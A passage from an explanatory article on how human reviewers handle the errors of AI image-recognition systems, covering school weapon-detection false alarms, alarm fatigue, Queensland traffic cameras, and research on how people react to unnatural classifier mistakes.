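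The Florida reviewer misread the picture. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that reviewers will tend to confirm a weapon because the computer has already reported one and seconds may matter. Alaimo's account supports this view. He said that school and police officials want an alert if there is even a fraction of a doubt. A reviewer who follows that policy will pass on many of the software's errors.

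Frequent false alarms can push reviewers the other way, toward dismissing alarms too readily. In the invented example, a person who rejected every alarm without looking would be right more than 9,999 times out of 10,000, but would dismiss the real gun. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of this "alarm fatigue". Managers could measure it by occasionally adding pictures with known answers to the queue, as long as a test picture could never trigger a real police response.

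Watching a system that rarely needs help is hard too. Uber relied on its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times.

People review far more images in Queensland, where the state uses image-recognition cameras to catch drivers who hold phones or don't wear seatbelts. Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns* cites an official audit as finding that in 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and narrowed them to 2.7 million for people to check, or about 7,400 a day. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that 114,000 fines followed reviews by both the camera company and the state's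 revenue office.

Only about 4 percent of the pictures that reached a person led to a fine. The other 96 percent were not all false recognitions, since a reviewer may have other reasons not to fine a driver. Still, fining a driver automatically for every flagged picture would clearly have been unacceptable. The Queensland Audit Office found that the transport department had not done a dedicated ethical risk assessment of the system. This kind of review also can't catch offences that the software misses, because people never see the pictures it discards. Reviewers in Nashville likewise could not confirm or reject an alert that the software never sent.

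### How people respond to strange errors

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates argue that people react much more negatively to unnatural mistakes than to familiar ones. They cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, rather than testing the claim themselves. But people could react this way to any visible error, so the tendency doesn't establish that they react worse to strange ones.

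They also cite Bansal and colleagues as finding that users are more forgiving when errors are predictable or resemble human reasoning. An error can have one of these properties without the other. A classifier that labelled every muffin "Chihuahua" would make a strange error, but a user could learn to expect it and ignore the label. A fairer test would show people two classifiers with the same number of errors, one making familiar mistakes and the other bizarre ones, and measure how often people relied on each. Varying the predictability of the errors separately would show which property matters more.

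After the search at Kenwood, one officer told the students that "AI is not the best", according to the lawsuit described by The New Republic. A Florida parent told News 6 that people were joking about a tuba shutting down the school. She thought they would have judged the system less harshly if the school had told them about the camouflage and the vest, which its letter to families didn't mention. These are anecdotes, but how strange an error seems apparently depends on how much people know about the picture.

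Less suspicion of a system isn't always an improvement. After correction, the skin-lesion system made a third fewer "non-human" errors but missed three more cancers. A doctor who heard only the first figure might check its benign results less carefully, even though they were no safer than before.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating some strange errors, because people make mistakes too, and a system that makes fewer serious ones may be the better choice even if some of its mistakes look absurd. Strange errors can also be the rarer kind, as they were in Vasudevan and colleagues' audit. Among Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's pet pictures, errors within a species outnumbered those between species by 2,437 to 1,843. This pattern doesn't always hold, though. Among the skin lesions, 70 percent of the uncorrected errors mistook benign lesions for malignant ones or the reverse.

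People can't easily prepare for errors they wouldn't make. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite work by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues finding that people's mistakes in face recognition mostly come from poor lighting or awkward angles, while models are more prone to matching two different people. A supervisor can see that a photograph is dark and ask for another, but has no such sign that a match is false. Similarly, someone who knows that a colleague confuses a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees can ask for a second opinion on large white dogs, but few people would think to double-check a hammer because it was standing upright outdoors. Few confusions in Vasudevan and colleagues' audit recurred often, so even a complete list of past ones would do little to help people anticipate the next.
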